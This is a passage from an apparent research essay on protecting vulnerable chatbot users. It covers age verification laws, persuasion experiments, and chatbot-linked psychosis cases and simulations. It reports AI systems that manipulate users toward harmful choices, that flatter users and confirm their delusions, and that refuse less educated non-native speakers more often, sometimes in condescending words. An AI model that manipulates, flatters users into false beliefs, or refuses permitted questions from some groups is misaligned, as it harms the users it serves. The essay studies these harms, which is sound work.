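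The proposal would also restrict what x may contain. By default, a chatbot could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, calls this a paradox of memory. A lonely child can become more attached to a companion that remembers yesterday's argument, but without that memory the companion may miss the danger to a child who mentioned suicidal thoughts the day before. Roeingh also notes that the same design can affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, so even a perfect age check would only sort users into broad groups.

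The KIDS Act is not law. The European Commission invites comments on it in *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*, and in mid-November the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog still described it as proposed.

American lawmakers are considering both approaches. eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* describes a Senate bill that would require a family account when a provider knows that a user is under 13. Another Senate bill, the *GUARD Act* (2026), would require chatbots to verify users' ages.

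State legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August, according to Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). Ambrose, who works at a Washington technology think tank, considers age verification ineffective and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

### Knowing whom to protect and whom to target

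A system that can recognise borrowers in distress can also be used to exploit them. Suppose a dishonest lender obtains the detector and sends C only to flagged users. If the detector's false alarms fall equally on ordinary and inexperienced borrowers, each message produces 0.125 extra bad loans, more than three times the 0.0385 it would produce if sent to everyone. Yet if everyone else receives the fact sheet, the average harm across the 1,000 users is 0.007, which easily meets the average standard.

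The detector's false alarms do this lender little harm, because C also sells some bad loans to the people flagged by mistake. An honest adviser, however, loses a recommendation with each false alarm. A mediocre detector may therefore be more useful to someone who wants to exploit users than to someone who wants to protect them.

Defenders can reply that chatbots already have much of this ability, since those in the experiments described earlier targeted vulnerable users without a purpose-built detector. Forbidding protective inference would not remove it. But a stored vulnerability score is easier to sell, leak or reuse than an ability built into a model, so the reply does not justify storing one.

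A better reply is to limit how the inference can be used. The developer can build the adviser so that a flag can only remove messages from those it may send, for example by replacing B with A, and can keep the flag out of marketing and training. An auditor could test the adviser by running the same conversations with the flag on and off and checking that flagged users never face more pressure.

Legislators can restrict the commercial uses. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act*, a June 2026 bill, would ban advertising targeted at children and the sale or sharing of their personal information. It defines an age signal as machine-readable information about whether a user has turned 18, which reveals far less than a psychological profile. ChatGPT already shows no ads to accounts it places in the teenage version, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

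### The price in privacy

Inferring which users need protection still requires personal data. ChatGPT's age prediction may use the general topics people discuss and the times of day they discuss them. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes OpenAI calling its approach "a privacy compromise for adults" that it considers worthwhile. The company has limited the compromise somewhat, since Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction.

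Distress is harder to handle this way because no document proves that a borrower is thinking clearly tonight, as a passport proves an adult's age. To challenge being flagged as distressed, she would have to tell the lender's chatbot more about her life. The chatbot can avoid some of this intrusion by analysing only the current conversation and deleting the result afterwards, but it would then miss someone whose distress shows only over several visits.

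### Worse answers for some users

Systems that adapt to users may also serve some of them badly. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Before each question they added a short biography of the user, varying the person's education, command of English and country of origin. All three chatbots tended to answer the same questions less accurately when the biography described someone with less education or a non-native speaker of English, and the drop was largest when both were true.

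Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer about 11 per cent of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6 per cent when it was given no user biography. Researchers found condescending or mocking language in 43.7 per cent of its refusals to less educated users and in under 1 per cent of those to highly educated ones. The model also withheld from less educated users in Iran or Russia some facts about nuclear power and anatomy that it gave to others.

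Newer models have replaced these three, so the numbers are weak evidence about today's chatbots. Real users also seldom begin with a biography. But the experiment demonstrates the risk that a system will repeatedly refuse the same kind of person. A limit on added harm would not prevent this if harm is measured against the system staying silent.

A developer can deal with this by also limiting how much worse the service may be for any group. The adviser may withhold a recommendation from a flagged borrower, but it must answer her factual questions as accurately as anyone else's. Testers can check this with little extra work by repeating the experiment with each new model. They would also catch a version for teenagers that mentioned crisis lines less often than its predecessor.

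### Letting users choose

Some of these objections are weaker if users decide what the system should know. A borrower could tell the adviser that she has just lost her job, or choose a setting that makes it send only fact sheets. The *Supplementary Report* (2026) from JCOTS, Virginia's legislative commission on technology, similarly recommends defaults that respect privacy, together with options that suit users' preferences. Declaring a vulnerability is still risky if the system has a sales goal, so the limits on how it may use a flag must also cover what users declare.

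People's reports about themselves are imperfect. Many children give a false date of birth, and most patients with a penicillin allergy on their medical record turn out not to be allergic when tested. Asking for unneeded caution, like recording an allergy the patient doesn't have, is a tolerable mistake here because the user can change the setting. But people in distress may not realise they need caution, and someone developing a delusion is especially unlikely to ask for it.

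Letting users set limits in advance can help with the first problem. In Britain, gamblers can use a scheme called GAMSTOP to bar themselves from all licensed gambling websites for at least six months, and they cannot cancel early. While well, a borrower with a recurrent illness could likewise tell the adviser to send no recommendations during an episode or late at night. She makes the judgement herself, and the system only has to check the time or watch for a few warning signs she has chosen. Someone facing a first crisis will have chosen nothing, so the developer still has to decide what the adviser does by default.

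## How much people differ in how easily they are persuaded

If every user of the loan adviser responded to a message in the same way, the average harm, the harm to the worst-off tenth and the harm to the most susceptible person would all be equal, and it would hardly matter whom the guarantee covered. If people differ only a little, the average standard protects them almost as well as a stricter one would. Critics of the average standard therefore need evidence that some people are much easier to persuade than others, or that the same amount of persuasion does some people much more harm.

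### What an experiment can measure

Nobody receives both the message and the baseline, so researchers have to infer how much people differ in susceptibility, either by comparing groups or by testing the same people repeatedly.

The spread of people's opinions says less about this than one might hope. Suppose opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of σ₀ after the baseline and σ₁ after the message. The standard deviation of the individual effects then lies somewhere between

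|σ₁ − σ₀| and σ₁ + σ₀.

If both are 25, the range runs from 0 to 50. At 0, the message moves everyone by the same amount. At 50, it reverses the ranking of opinions, so the people who would have been most in favour become the most opposed. That is far-fetched, but the trial data alone don't rule it out.

Comparing groups can also miss a few highly susceptible people if they are spread evenly across the groups. If a message moves 99 per cent of the people in every group by 9 points and the other 1 per cent by 50, the average shift in every group is 9.4 points. These few are also hard to detect from the overall spread of opinions, because the standard deviation rises only from 25 to 25.3 if susceptibility is unrelated to people's starting opinions.

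### Evidence that people move together

The older evidence comes mostly from politics. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021) draws on 23 survey experiments of how people respond to arguments and evidence about public policy. Coppock argues that people from different groups move in the same direction and by about the same amount. An argument for immigration, for example, makes both supporters and opponents of immigration slightly more favourable to it. On a graph, the two groups' views form parallel lines because the gap between them stays about the same.

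Many psychologists had expected unwelcome evidence to strengthen people's existing views. A well-known 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper seemed to show this. They gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same mixed evidence and asked how their views had changed, and each side reported becoming more convinced. Coppock considers such designs weak and finds that stronger designs lead to the opposite conclusion.

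Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people. The effects were small whichever party the viewer supported.

The largest test with chatbots examined whether having information about a person helps to persuade them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it. The researchers trained others on data that also included nine facts about each participant, such as age, gender and party. In a third version, a second model used all this information to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

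The content of a model's messages mattered much more than whether the model had information about the user. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Tailoring messages to the user added 0.43 points, and no method of tailoring added more than 1. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive, and two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points.

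This supports the average standard less than it seems to. Tailoring helps when different people respond best to different arguments. Its benefit doesn't show whether some people respond more strongly to every argument. If one user changes her view by 2 points whichever argument she hears and another changes his by 40, their responses differ twentyfold, but matching arguments to users wouldn't persuade either of them more.

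Hackenburg and colleagues did find one large difference. Participants who initially disagreed with the model's position moved more, by 15.2 points on average. This may be partly because they had more room to move, since someone who already agrees at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), however, Matz, Teeny and colleagues found that messages written by ChatGPT were more persuasive when it tailored them to readers' psychological profiles, such as how extraverted they were. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the results may conflict because researchers define personalisation differently. The format could also matter. Unlike a written message, a chatbot can adapt to what people tell it, even if it starts with no information about them. Hackenburg and colleagues may therefore have compared two kinds of tailored conversation.

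Even if a message persuaded everyone equally, it could harm some people more than others. Suppose a sales pitch raises every borrower's chance of taking a loan by 10 percentage points. On reflection, 2 per cent of the ordinary borrowers it sways would reject the loan, compared with 70 per cent of those in distress. The added harm is then 0.002 for an ordinary borrower and 0.07 for one in distress, which is above the tolerance of 0.05. These numbers are invented, but people with little money or time to recover will often lose more from the same mistake.

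### Personality and trust in AI

Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, looked for people who are easier to influence. In their Talk2AI project, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with one of four chatbots about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about maths. After each conversation, they rated how much it had changed their views. People reported more change if they trusted AI more, were more agreeable or extraverted, or scored higher on "need for cognition", the tendency to enjoy effortful thought.

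Each person took part four times, so the researchers could also estimate how consistent each person was. Measured traits and features of the conversations explained about 17 per cent of the variation in reported change. Other stable differences between people explained a further 38 per cent, and the remaining 45 per cent came from week-to-week changes and noise. If these figures reflect real influence, people differ a good deal, and a system with data on a user's personality still could not predict most of the difference.

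These results may not reflect real influence. Like Lord, Ross and Lepper, the researchers asked people to judge their own change of mind. Agreeable people might say every week that a conversation influenced them, just to be polite. The study also lacked a comparison group that had no conversation. The claim in the paper's title, that chatbots can persuade *only* susceptible people, goes well beyond this evidence.

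*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion by checking whether people changed their answers. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In three of the four experiments, participants also completed a questionnaire meant to measure susceptibility to persuasion. Those who scored one standard deviation higher were only 3.9 percentage points more likely to adopt the adviser's answer.

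The situation mattered far more. When participants got no feedback on whether earlier advice had been right, the model led them to change 89 per cent of the answers they were unsure of. In a separate experiment, it led people to change 44 per cent of the correct answers they were confident about. A questionnaire about someone's general character would not measure this, because the same person is sure of some things and unsure of others.

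The two projects found opposite results for need for cognition. People who enjoy effortful thought were harder to persuade in the experiments by Jones and colleagues but reported more change in Talk2AI. Both results could be right. Thinking hard may help someone spot the flaw in a false answer to a physics puzzle, and it may also help them find good arguments about climate change that they hadn't considered. If so, the trait makes people better at telling good arguments from bad ones, rather than more or less susceptible overall.

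Trust in AI is also an inconsistent predictor of who is persuaded. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) found that general trust in AI did not predict who would reverse a moral judgement after ChatGPT argued against it. People who had been less confident in their judgement were more likely to change their minds, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

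### Different subjects and countries

The nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues show how much persuasion depends on the topic. The table gives the share of participants who came to agree with the position that the cards or the model promoted, among those who at first disagreed with it.

| Subject | Static cards | Gemini with a covert goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
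| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

When the model had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, the share of participants who changed their minds about finance was 27 percentage points higher with the model than with the cards. In health, it was 6 points lower, a gap small enough to be chance. Participants also rated the model as less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, so its performance may explain the difference between the two topics as much as the audience does. A developer who tested a system only on health questions could badly underestimate its influence on investors.

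Results also differed by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference. On health and public policy, participants in India were more likely to act, for example by signing a petition, but fewer of them became more convinced of a view they already leaned towards.

These comparisons combine people who talked to the model with people who read the cards. They show how often people in each country changed their minds or acted, but the model's own effect could still be similar everywhere. To find out, the researchers would have to compare the model with the cards separately in each country. Still, the tests show that a developer shouldn't assume a limit verified in London also holds in Delhi.

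### Children and older adults

Young children often don't realise that someone is trying to persuade them. In a 1974 study, Robertson and Rossiter asked American schoolboys about television advertising. Only about half of the first-graders understood that advertisements are meant to make people buy things, compared with almost all of the fifth-graders. A chatbot's sales pitch may be harder to recognise than an advertisement, because it can come in the middle of help with homework.

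But people can recognise persuasion without resisting it. Livingstone and Helsper reviewed research on food advertising in 2006 and found no good evidence that teenagers were less affected than younger children, even though teenagers understood advertising better. The large chatbot trials can't settle the question because they recruited adults. Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Carrillo and colleagues accepted anyone under 18.

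There is some direct evidence about older adults. Tamura and colleagues gave two versions of the trolley problem to 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83. Participants judged whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. ChatGPT then argued against whatever each participant had decided.

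About a third of the participants reversed their judgement in each version. Older participants were somewhat more likely to do so, and their ratings moved significantly further in the switch version. In the footbridge version, older people with lower scores on cognitive tests were the most likely to adopt ChatGPT's view.

The study was small and exploratory, and it had no comparison group that reconsidered the question without ChatGPT. Some people would probably have changed their answers anyway. Changing one's mind about a trolley problem also does no harm, so the results concern susceptibility rather than vulnerability.

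Age made little difference to reported opinion change in Talk2AI, where the oldest participants were 69. Among Americans who report fraud to the Federal Trade Commission, people in their twenties are more likely to have lost money than people in their seventies, but older people who lose money typically lose more. Fraud complaints are not a random sample, but the pattern suggests that a guarantee should count how much people lose as well as how often they are fooled.

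### Distraction, fatigue and impairment

The best evidence on how mental state affects persuasion comes from experiments that predate chatbots. In *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) gave people crime reports in which red text marked false statements. Some participants had to watch for certain digits on the screen while they read. These distracted participants recommended prison sentences nearly twice as long when the false statements made the crime look worse as when they made it look milder. The false statements made little difference to people who could concentrate.

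Petty, Wells and Brock reported in 1976 that distraction made students more receptive to weak arguments and less receptive to strong ones, apparently because they could not think properly about either. A distracted borrower might therefore benefit less from the loan adviser's sound recommendation in message B and be more easily misled by the false deadline in message C.

Fatigue could plausibly have a similar effect, but researchers have hardly examined it in chatbot trials. They usually test people once and don't record how tired they are.

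Someone's judgement about scams may weaken years before a doctor notices anything wrong. Boyle and colleagues followed 935 older people without dementia for about six years, and reported in 2019 that those who were less aware of scams at the start were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. Tamura and colleagues found their link with cognitive ability among people who reported no history of dementia or of any neurological or psychiatric disorder. How people with dementia would respond is unknown.

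### Expertise and confidence

Jones and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at first, but were no better at resisting the adviser once it disagreed with them. In probability, they were slightly worse. Few participants called themselves advanced, so the study provides little evidence about real specialists.

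Confidence in a particular answer did help people resist persuasion, especially when they were right. For people who started with the right answer, the model's estimated chance of talking them out of it fell from 82 per cent if they were 50 per cent confident to 60 per cent if they were 90 per cent confident. For people who started with a wrong answer, it fell only from 83 to 77 per cent, so overconfident people in these experiments were still fairly easy to correct. But even confident people with the right answer usually gave way, which is worrying for anyone who relies on users to protect themselves from manipulation.

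Knowing about AI seems to help people resist persuasion in some studies but not in others. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people who knew more about AI trusted its competence less, but their knowledge had no clear link to how far it persuaded them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which a general warning before the conversation gave people some protection. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports a similar benefit from about 15 minutes of training.

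A possible explanation is that a warning puts people on their guard for the conversation they are about to have, whereas general knowledge may not come to mind when they need it. If so, susceptibility depends partly on what the developer shows users. A warning could reduce harm for everyone without anyone having to identify the most susceptible people, although those who are distracted or distressed may be the least likely to take it in.

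### Emotion and money worries

Strong emotion seems to make people easier to defraud. In *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults* (2018), Kircanski and colleagues put people into an excited, angry or calm state and then showed them misleading advertisements. Participants who became excited or angry were keener to buy the advertised products than those who stayed calm. The effect was similar for people in their thirties and people over 65. Excitement and anger also had similar effects, so an adviser that watched only for signs of distress would miss people whose excitement made them easier to defraud.

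*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this with chatbots. In the study, 233 people imagined either buying a product or dealing with an emotional problem such as a conflict. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. Some people consulted a helpful assistant, while others consulted one that secretly promoted a harmful option.

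In the financial scenarios, about 60 per cent of choices shifted towards a harmful option after a conversation with a manipulative assistant. The paper gives two figures for the helpful assistant, 28 and 36 per cent. In the emotional scenarios, the shares were about 42 per cent with the manipulative assistant and about 13 per cent with the helpful one.

Personal characteristics predicted much less. People with lower self-esteem made more harmful financial choices. Unemployed people tended to do worse than those in full-time work, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers checked many characteristics, so one or two weak associations would be unsurprising even if none mattered. They had also left out many of the people most likely to differ, so the lack of strong predictors is not evidence that people are alike.

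### The people missing from the trials

Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress. This was reasonable, because the study exposed participants to manipulation, but it means the results describe only people who were well enough to take part.

Other studies exclude vulnerable people less deliberately. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited people who do online surveys for money, and turned away anyone who failed a writing test. Carrillo and colleagues invited 2,545 people, of whom 814 completed all four conversations. People in crisis are probably less likely than most to complete four weekly conversations with a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues leave the study of how vulnerable people are exploited to future work.

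Vulnerable people who do take part are too few to study. If they made up 1 per cent of participants in the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues, there would be about 101 of them, or some 34 in each of the three conditions and about four per condition in each study. Even if the researchers could identify and pool all 101, they could reliably detect an unusual effect only if the share of people whose minds the model changed was about 33 percentage points higher in this group than among everyone else. If none of the 34 people in a condition came to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 9 per cent by the 3/n rule.

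The loan example shows which standards suffer most from this. Suppose a trial of the adviser leaves out all ten borrowers in distress:

| | All 1,000 users | Without the ten in distress |
|---|---|---|
| Average added harm of B | 0.0137 | 0.0118 |
| Highest added harm of B | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Average added harm of C | 0.0385 | 0.0318 |
| Highest added harm of C | 0.70 | 0.15 |

The averages fall by less than a fifth, and both messages still pass the average standard. But the highest harm from B falls from 0.20 to 0.03, so B now appears to pass the worst-case standard, which it actually fails. Current trials are therefore reasonable evidence for a promise about the average user but very poor evidence for a promise about everyone. They are also poor evidence that a promise about everyone is unnecessary, because they leave out the most susceptible people.

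### A study that could settle the question

A better study would test the same people many times. Each participant could have 40 short conversations with an AI over two months, each about a different minor choice, such as which of two phone contracts to take. The AI would argue for the worse option in a random half of the conversations and give a neutral comparison in the rest. Participants would rate both options on a 100-point scale and get a small bonus for choosing well, and the researchers would explain everything afterwards.

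Suppose a typical person moves 10 points towards the worse contract, and one person in a hundred moves 40. If one person's ratings vary from one choice to the next with a standard deviation of 20, the estimate of that person's effect has a standard error of

20 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 6.3 points.

That is precise enough to tell the two kinds of person apart fairly well. Among 3,000 participants, a cut-off of 25 points would pick out nearly all of the 30 highly susceptible people, along with about 26 ordinary ones who exceeded it by chance. Holding 40 more conversations with each of these roughly 56 people would remove almost all the false alarms. The first round would take 120,000 conversations, only about a third more than the 91,000 that Hackenburg and colleagues analysed.

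Before each conversation, participants would report how they had slept, how they felt and whether they were worried about money. The researchers could then compare how easily each person was persuaded on good and bad days. They would also need to recruit separately through debt charities, memory clinics and mental health services, have clinicians on hand, and let participants withdraw their consent at any time. Children would need a separate version of the study and their parents' agreement.

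If hardly anyone was unusually easy to persuade, even among those recruited through clinics and charities, a standard based on the average user would miss little of the risk in everyday choices. If the same people were unusually easy to persuade week after week, the developer would need to protect that minority, either by naming it in the guarantee or by setting a limit for the worst-off share of users. If instead most people became unusually easy to persuade on their bad days, a list of vulnerable groups would miss much of the risk. The developer would then need either a limit strict enough to protect anyone on their worst day or a system that could recognise when a user was having a bad day.

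No ethics committee would let researchers run the same experiment with messages that might cause a delusion or a suicide attempt, so evidence about harms this serious has to come mainly from people who have already suffered them.

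## Who comes to serious harm with chatbots

Some people have lost touch with reality while using a chatbot, and some have died. If the victims all come from groups a developer can name beforehand, such as people with a psychotic illness, the guarantee can set a separate limit for those groups. But if anyone can become vulnerable to such harm, a list of groups will miss many victims.

### From rates to numbers of people

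OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) has the broadest figures, and estimates how many users show signs of a crisis in a given week. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million at about that time. The service has grown since, so the table also applies the same rates to a billion weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Among 800 million | Among a billion |
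|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so the rows overlap. OpenAI also warns that its system flags some people by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of users, mistakes would make up most of the 0.07 per cent in the top row.

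It is unclear from the published weekly rate whether the same people are in trouble each week. The total for a year could range from 560,000, if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week. The true total must be between these figures, because episodes often last for weeks or months.

The rates also don't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone, because any service with 800 million users will have many people in crisis among them. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, and in US government surveys more than 1 per cent of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year.

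Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring influence, because they rated what Claude said as well as the user's state. They found a severe risk to the user's grasp of reality, such as Claude confirming a delusion, in 0.076 per cent of conversations, and signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent. At 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean 76,000 and 48,000 conversations. The researchers think 0.048 per cent is probably a minimum, because people who act on a false belief don't always come back and mention it.

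Vulnerability in these conversations was a matter of degree. In a chart in its summary of the study, Anthropic reports moderate vulnerability in about one conversation in 55 and mild vulnerability in about one in 40. Including the severe cases, about one conversation in 22 involved some degree of vulnerability. The risk of distortion rose fairly steadily with each level, so there was no obvious place to draw a line between vulnerable users and everyone else.

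Signs of actual distortion were most strongly associated with treating Claude as an authority or becoming attached to it. Someone can develop either tendency through using a chatbot, without belonging to any recognised group. Most of the vulnerable users had at least some support from other people, and more had strong support than had none.

### Patients with and without a psychiatric history

Some published cases involve people whom no list of vulnerable groups would have included. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis, then turned to it for advice on self-development. Within eight weeks he was severely manic. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the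 stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. He started using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut off his family.

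In other cases, the chatbot was one of several possible causes. PsyPost describes a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic before and understood how chatbots work. But she had depression and anxiety, took stimulants for attention-deficit disorder, and had been awake for 36 hours. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose mania was caused by drugs. The chatbot appeared to back up his delusions and contradict medical advice. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who came to hospital with delusions of grandeur after exchanging thousands of messages with a chatbot that suggested she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, fluctuating confusion and total insomnia, which can point to a physical illness.

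Hospital records give a less selective picture. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 people (0.013 per cent) whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened a psychosis. The chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 of the 28, and to set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases.

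Seventeen of these 28 people were having their first psychotic episode, so a guarantee covering only people with a known psychotic illness would have missed most of them. A guarantee for everyone who had taken psychiatric medication would have covered 25 of the 28. But about one American adult in five receives mental health treatment in a single year, so that group would be far too large to count as a small exception.

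The study probably missed many cases, because it could find only patients whose clinicians had recorded their use of AI. It also left out people who never sought care, who may have the least psychiatric history. Bergson and colleagues say that their figure of 0.013 per cent agrees with OpenAI's estimates, one of which is that 0.01 per cent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This agreement means little, because the first figure is a share of patients over more than three years and the second is a share of individual messages.

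In Denmark, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients, according to PsyPost, and found 38 (0.07 per cent) whose chatbot use may have harmed them, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Østergaard told Neuroscience News that these cases were only "the tip of the iceberg". The researchers also found patients whose chatbot use may have helped them, for example to understand their symptoms.

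### Which came first

Many cases like the Danish student's would occur even if chatbots had no effect. A 2019 review by Jongsma and colleagues put the rate of first psychotic episodes at about 27 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, 800 million users would have some 216,000 first episodes a year. Many of these people would have no history of mental illness, and some would be using a chatbot heavily when they fell ill. When Chandra and colleagues wrote their paper, the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, had documented almost 300 cases, too few to show that chatbots have made psychosis more common.

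Changes in a person's mental state can also cause heavy chatbot use rather than result from it. People who are becoming manic sleep less and talk more, so long nights with a chatbot may be an early symptom. Someone who is starting to suspect a conspiracy may turn to a chatbot because friends have stopped listening.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines the logs of 19 users, selected because they had come to harm and their logs showed delusions. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages contained flattery or undue agreement, and 21 per cent misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. About one in three messages in which a user admitted to thoughts of violence drew encouragement from the chatbot. Without logs from equally heavy users who stayed well, nobody can say how much the flattery raised the risk.

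A manipulation guarantee limits added harm, so a chatbot can break it by worsening an illness it didn't start. If a man with early mania would have recovered in a week with neutral replies, but flattery keeps him ill for two months, the extra weeks are added harm. The 18 Vanderbilt patients whose symptoms a chatbot seemed to amplify would therefore count as harmed, if their notes were right. Whether a chatbot can start an illness matters more for deciding whom to protect, because one that can only worsen an existing illness threatens fewer people than one that can make a healthy person ill.

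### A perfect reasoner and a flattering chatbot

It is tempting to think that only irrational people need protection from flattery. Chandra and colleagues tested this idea with a simulated user who reasons perfectly. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for weighing new evidence. She starts out undecided about some claim, such as that vaccines are safe, and gives it a probability of 50 per cent. In the simulation, the claim is true. Each round of conversation then has four steps:

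1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are safe, she says so with a probability of 70 per cent, and otherwise says that they are dangerous.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each has a 60 per cent chance of favouring the truth and a 40 per cent chance of favouring the falsehood.
3. The chatbot replies. With probability π, it gives whatever reply will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent a fact. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
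4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The chatbot isn't trying to convince her of either side. It just agrees with her, and π measures how often.

In the basic version, the user assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Each reply then multiplies or divides her odds of the falsehood by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. To become 99 per cent sure of the falsehood, which means odds of 99 to 1, she needs 12 more replies for it than for the truth, because 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130. If the chatbot really is impartial, the chance that she ever becomes this sure is (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8 per cent.

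Flattery makes this much more likely, because her beliefs and the chatbot's replies influence each other. Once she has received three more replies supporting the falsehood than supporting the truth, she is 77 per cent sure of the falsehood. She therefore states it in about 77 per cent of rounds, and a chatbot that always flatters supports it each time she does.

Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations with a chatbot that flatters the user with probability π. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π. The share of users who became 99 per cent sure of a falsehood rose with π. It was significantly above the rate with an impartial chatbot even when π was 0.1, and it reached half when π was 1. When π is 1, the replies contain no information about the world, so the user becomes certain of whichever side she leaned towards early on. The researchers cite an estimate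 that leading models flatter users 50 to 70 per cent of the time.

They then stopped the chatbot from inventing facts, but let it choose which of the two true ones to report. When the user states the falsehood, the chance that at least one fact supports it is 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent. A chatbot that always flatters can therefore usually back her up without lying, although most facts support the truth. Once she is more than 71 per cent sure of the falsehood, the next reply is more likely than not to make her surer. Under these rules, about 15 per cent of users would eventually become 99 per cent sure of it if the conversation never ended. Banning false statements helps a good deal but leaves a serious risk.

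In the last version, the user knows that the chatbot may flatter her and estimates how often it does so during the conversation. False certainty became much rarer. It was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when the flattery rate, π, was between 0.1 and 0.5, but less so at higher values, because constant flattery is easy to spot. Selected facts fooled an informed user more often than invented ones, probably because selection is harder to detect. Real users can also notice the flattery and carry on. Torres and Allan Brooks, a user who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both continued after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

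A person who reasons flawlessly can still need protection if she is mistaken about her source. The average consumer in EU law is reasonably observant and well-informed, and the user in the basic version lacks only the information.

But the informed user is better protected than the paper's title suggests. Suppose her initial uncertainty about π matches the range of chatbots she might meet. Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then implies that, averaged over that range, she becomes 99 per cent sure of the falsehood in at most one conversation in 99. This is far below a half, but it could still include a great many people if the chatbot is popular.

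The simulation also leaves out much of what happens in real cases. The user hears from nobody except the chatbot and never loses sleep. She also starts out undecided about whether she lives in a false universe, though few people are undecided about this. If she initially gave that idea a probability of 1 per cent, she would need 23 more replies for it than against it, instead of 12, and at first she would mention it only about once in 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues show that flattery can produce false certainty without any error of reasoning, but their simulation can't show how often this happens in real people or that such certainty amounts to psychosis.

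### Simulated patients

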